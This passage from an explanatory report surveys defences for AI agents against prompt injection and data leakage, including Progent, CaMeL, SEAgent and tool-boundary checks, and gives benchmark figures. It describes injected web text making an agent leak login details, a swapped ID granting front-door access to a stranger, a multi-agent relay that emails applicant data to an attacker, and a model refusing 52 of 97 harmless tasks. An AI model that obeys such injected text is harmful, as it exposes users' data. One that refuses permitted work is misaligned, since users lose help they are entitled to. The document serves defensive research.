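| The notes and a tool that can email anyone | The landlord gets the notes |
| The notes and a tool that can email only the partner | The partner gets a misleading summary |
| The notes and a tool that only drafts emails | The landlord gets the notes if the person sends the draft without checking the address |

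Limiting the email tool to the partner's address is the best option here, because the agent can still finish the job. The elastic system that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed forbids combining all three properties in one session, so it would refuse the email tool. Refusing is safer when nobody knows the right recipient in advance, but it would stop this task.

Removing an agent's email tool may not stop it from leaking data. Willison notes that an agent can also leak data by loading an image from a website or giving the person a link to click. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, in which text on a web page made Google's coding program Antigravity collect login details from a user's workspace and leak them through its browser.

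A mailbox can supply all three properties by itself if the agent has both of the scopes that Google recommends for its Gmail server.

### After the agent has read the file

A narrow grant can't control where a file goes once an agent has read it, just as a photo picker can't stop an app from uploading a picked photo. The model normally runs on the developer's or a supplier's computers, so the person depends on that company's promises about how it will store and use the data.

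A photo app's developer decides in advance what the app does with photos, and an app store can examine the program, but an agent decides during the task, when a stranger's text may influence it. The agent may also carry that text into a later task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search result that tells an agent to grant location access the next time the user asks for something. The paper's system clears the agent's context after each request. If a later request needs earlier material, the system restores it with a record of its source.

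Agents are easier to control than phone apps in one respect. A phone's operating system can't follow a photo through an app's code, but an agent needs a tool for almost anything it does outside the conversation. Software between the model and its tools can therefore check both whether the agent may read a file and what it does afterward.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules, which can cover the tool's arguments as well as its name. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is `alice`. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

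A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, then compares the old and new rules. If every call that the new rules allow was already allowed, Progent accepts the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. In the example of the "TODOs" email:

1. The first rules let the agent search only for that email.
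2. The email shows that the agent also has to read recent messages, look up the user's Slack name and post on Slack. Adding those tools needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`. Progent automatically limits Slack messages to that name.
4. The injected message asks the agent to forward the inbox. If this persuades the language model to propose an email tool, Progent asks for approval again, and the user can refuse.

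Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with prompt injections. When every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically, to simulate a careless user, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The initial rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so the approvals would probably be less tiresome than a prompt for every action.

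The tests are better evidence about actions than about reading, because the researchers let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also argues that Progent doesn't protect the agent's written answers and that its guarantees depend on correct rules. Progent could stop the agent from emailing the landlord, for example, but not from giving the partner a false summary.

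Users can run Progent as a proxy without changing the agent, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

### CaMeL's separation of plans and data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it uses two language models. The planner sees the user's request and writes a program. The reader processes documents and messages but has no tools. For the lease notes, the planner might write:

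```python
notes = read_file("lease-notes")
summary = reader("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email(to="partner@example.com", body=summary)
```

The landlord's hidden sentence can change the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and can apply rules to that value, such as not sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to see it.

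This design doesn't suit the "TODOs" email, because the planner would have to write the program without seeing the list of tasks. It also leaves the values in the program open to attack. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent to give the user's daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text replaced the ID, so the agent followed the correct plan but gave access to the wrong person. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) likewise found CaMeL much less effective against false data than against injected instructions.

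CaMeL can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which CaMeL protected each agent. A coordinating agent fetched details of job applicants and asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's request included the summary, which contained an attacker's instruction. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the details to the attacker. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The researchers fixed it by passing instructions and data through separate channels.

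### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a system enforces central rules that the programs it controls can't change. SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, applies this to agents. Someone first labels each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive it is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are personal. While the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information could have moved between tools, and checks the graph against the rules before each tool call.

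One rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read untrusted outside material. Another blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The email rule would stop the lease notes from reaching the landlord, but it would also stop the partner from getting the summary. The researchers suggest adding conditions to such rules, such as whether an address belongs to a trusted domain.

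SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. The researchers measured lost usefulness on another benchmark, API-Bank, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The drop was larger on tasks that needed two tools, from 74.39% to 50%. Because the two benchmarks used different tasks, these results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would block.

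### Checks at the tool boundary

Millstone and colleagues put the limits in a component between the agent and the online service. This component can refuse a call, narrow a search before it runs, and remove records or fields from the response before the model sees them. An agent with a credential for every project could then see only the issues in one project, and not the confidential notes on them. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and rules for a particular agent can only reduce it.

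The tests used mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two services that organisations use to track work and support requests. The agents ran on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Telling the agents to follow six written rules about handling data reduced the share of answers that revealed an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the agents in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules and none with the boundary in place.

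Withholding a fact doesn't stop an agent from working it out. In four of 1,065 trials, the agent gave a protected email address that it had inferred from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, it searched a hidden field and learned about the field's contents from the number of matches.

The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system, so independent tests would be useful. The researchers did not test that version.

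### Attack success and lost work

| Defence | Test | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL on each agent | MultiAgentDojo for attacks, AssetOpsBench for completion | 12.9% to 0.2% | Down 21.6 percentage points |
| CaMeL with GPT-4o mini | Generated office tasks | 45% to 5% | 70% to 32.5%, under attack |
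| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for completion | 39.14% to 0% | 72.97% to 68.29% of tool calls correct |
| Tool boundary | Mock Jira and ServiceNow | 57.6% to 0.2% | 79.1% to 60.9% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because the tests used different tasks and models. For the tool boundary, "attack success" means that protected data reached the agent or its answer, or that a forbidden change went through, even if no one attacked. The tool boundary's drop in task completion also includes 12 of the 71 tasks that the rules were meant to refuse or hold for approval. Agents completed 90% of the work on the five tasks that the rules left unchanged.

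All of these results date from 2025 or later, but some come from older models. Shi and colleagues mainly used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The GPT-4o mini result in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also comes from a 2024 model and covers only 40 generated cases.

Newer models resist many of the standard attacks even with no added defence. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on undefended models succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. *AutoDojo* supports this warning, as its generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, more often than the standard attacks did.

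A model that resists attacks can also refuse harmless tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 such tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks.

CaMeL also seems to reduce task completion less as models improve, probably because a better planner can write a working program without seeing the data. The average drop was 13.4 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 21.6 across all five models.

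The trade-off is worse for agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL so that the planner writes instructions for every screen the agent might meet. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still send the agent to a malicious website, because the plan already included instructions for dealing with cookie notices.
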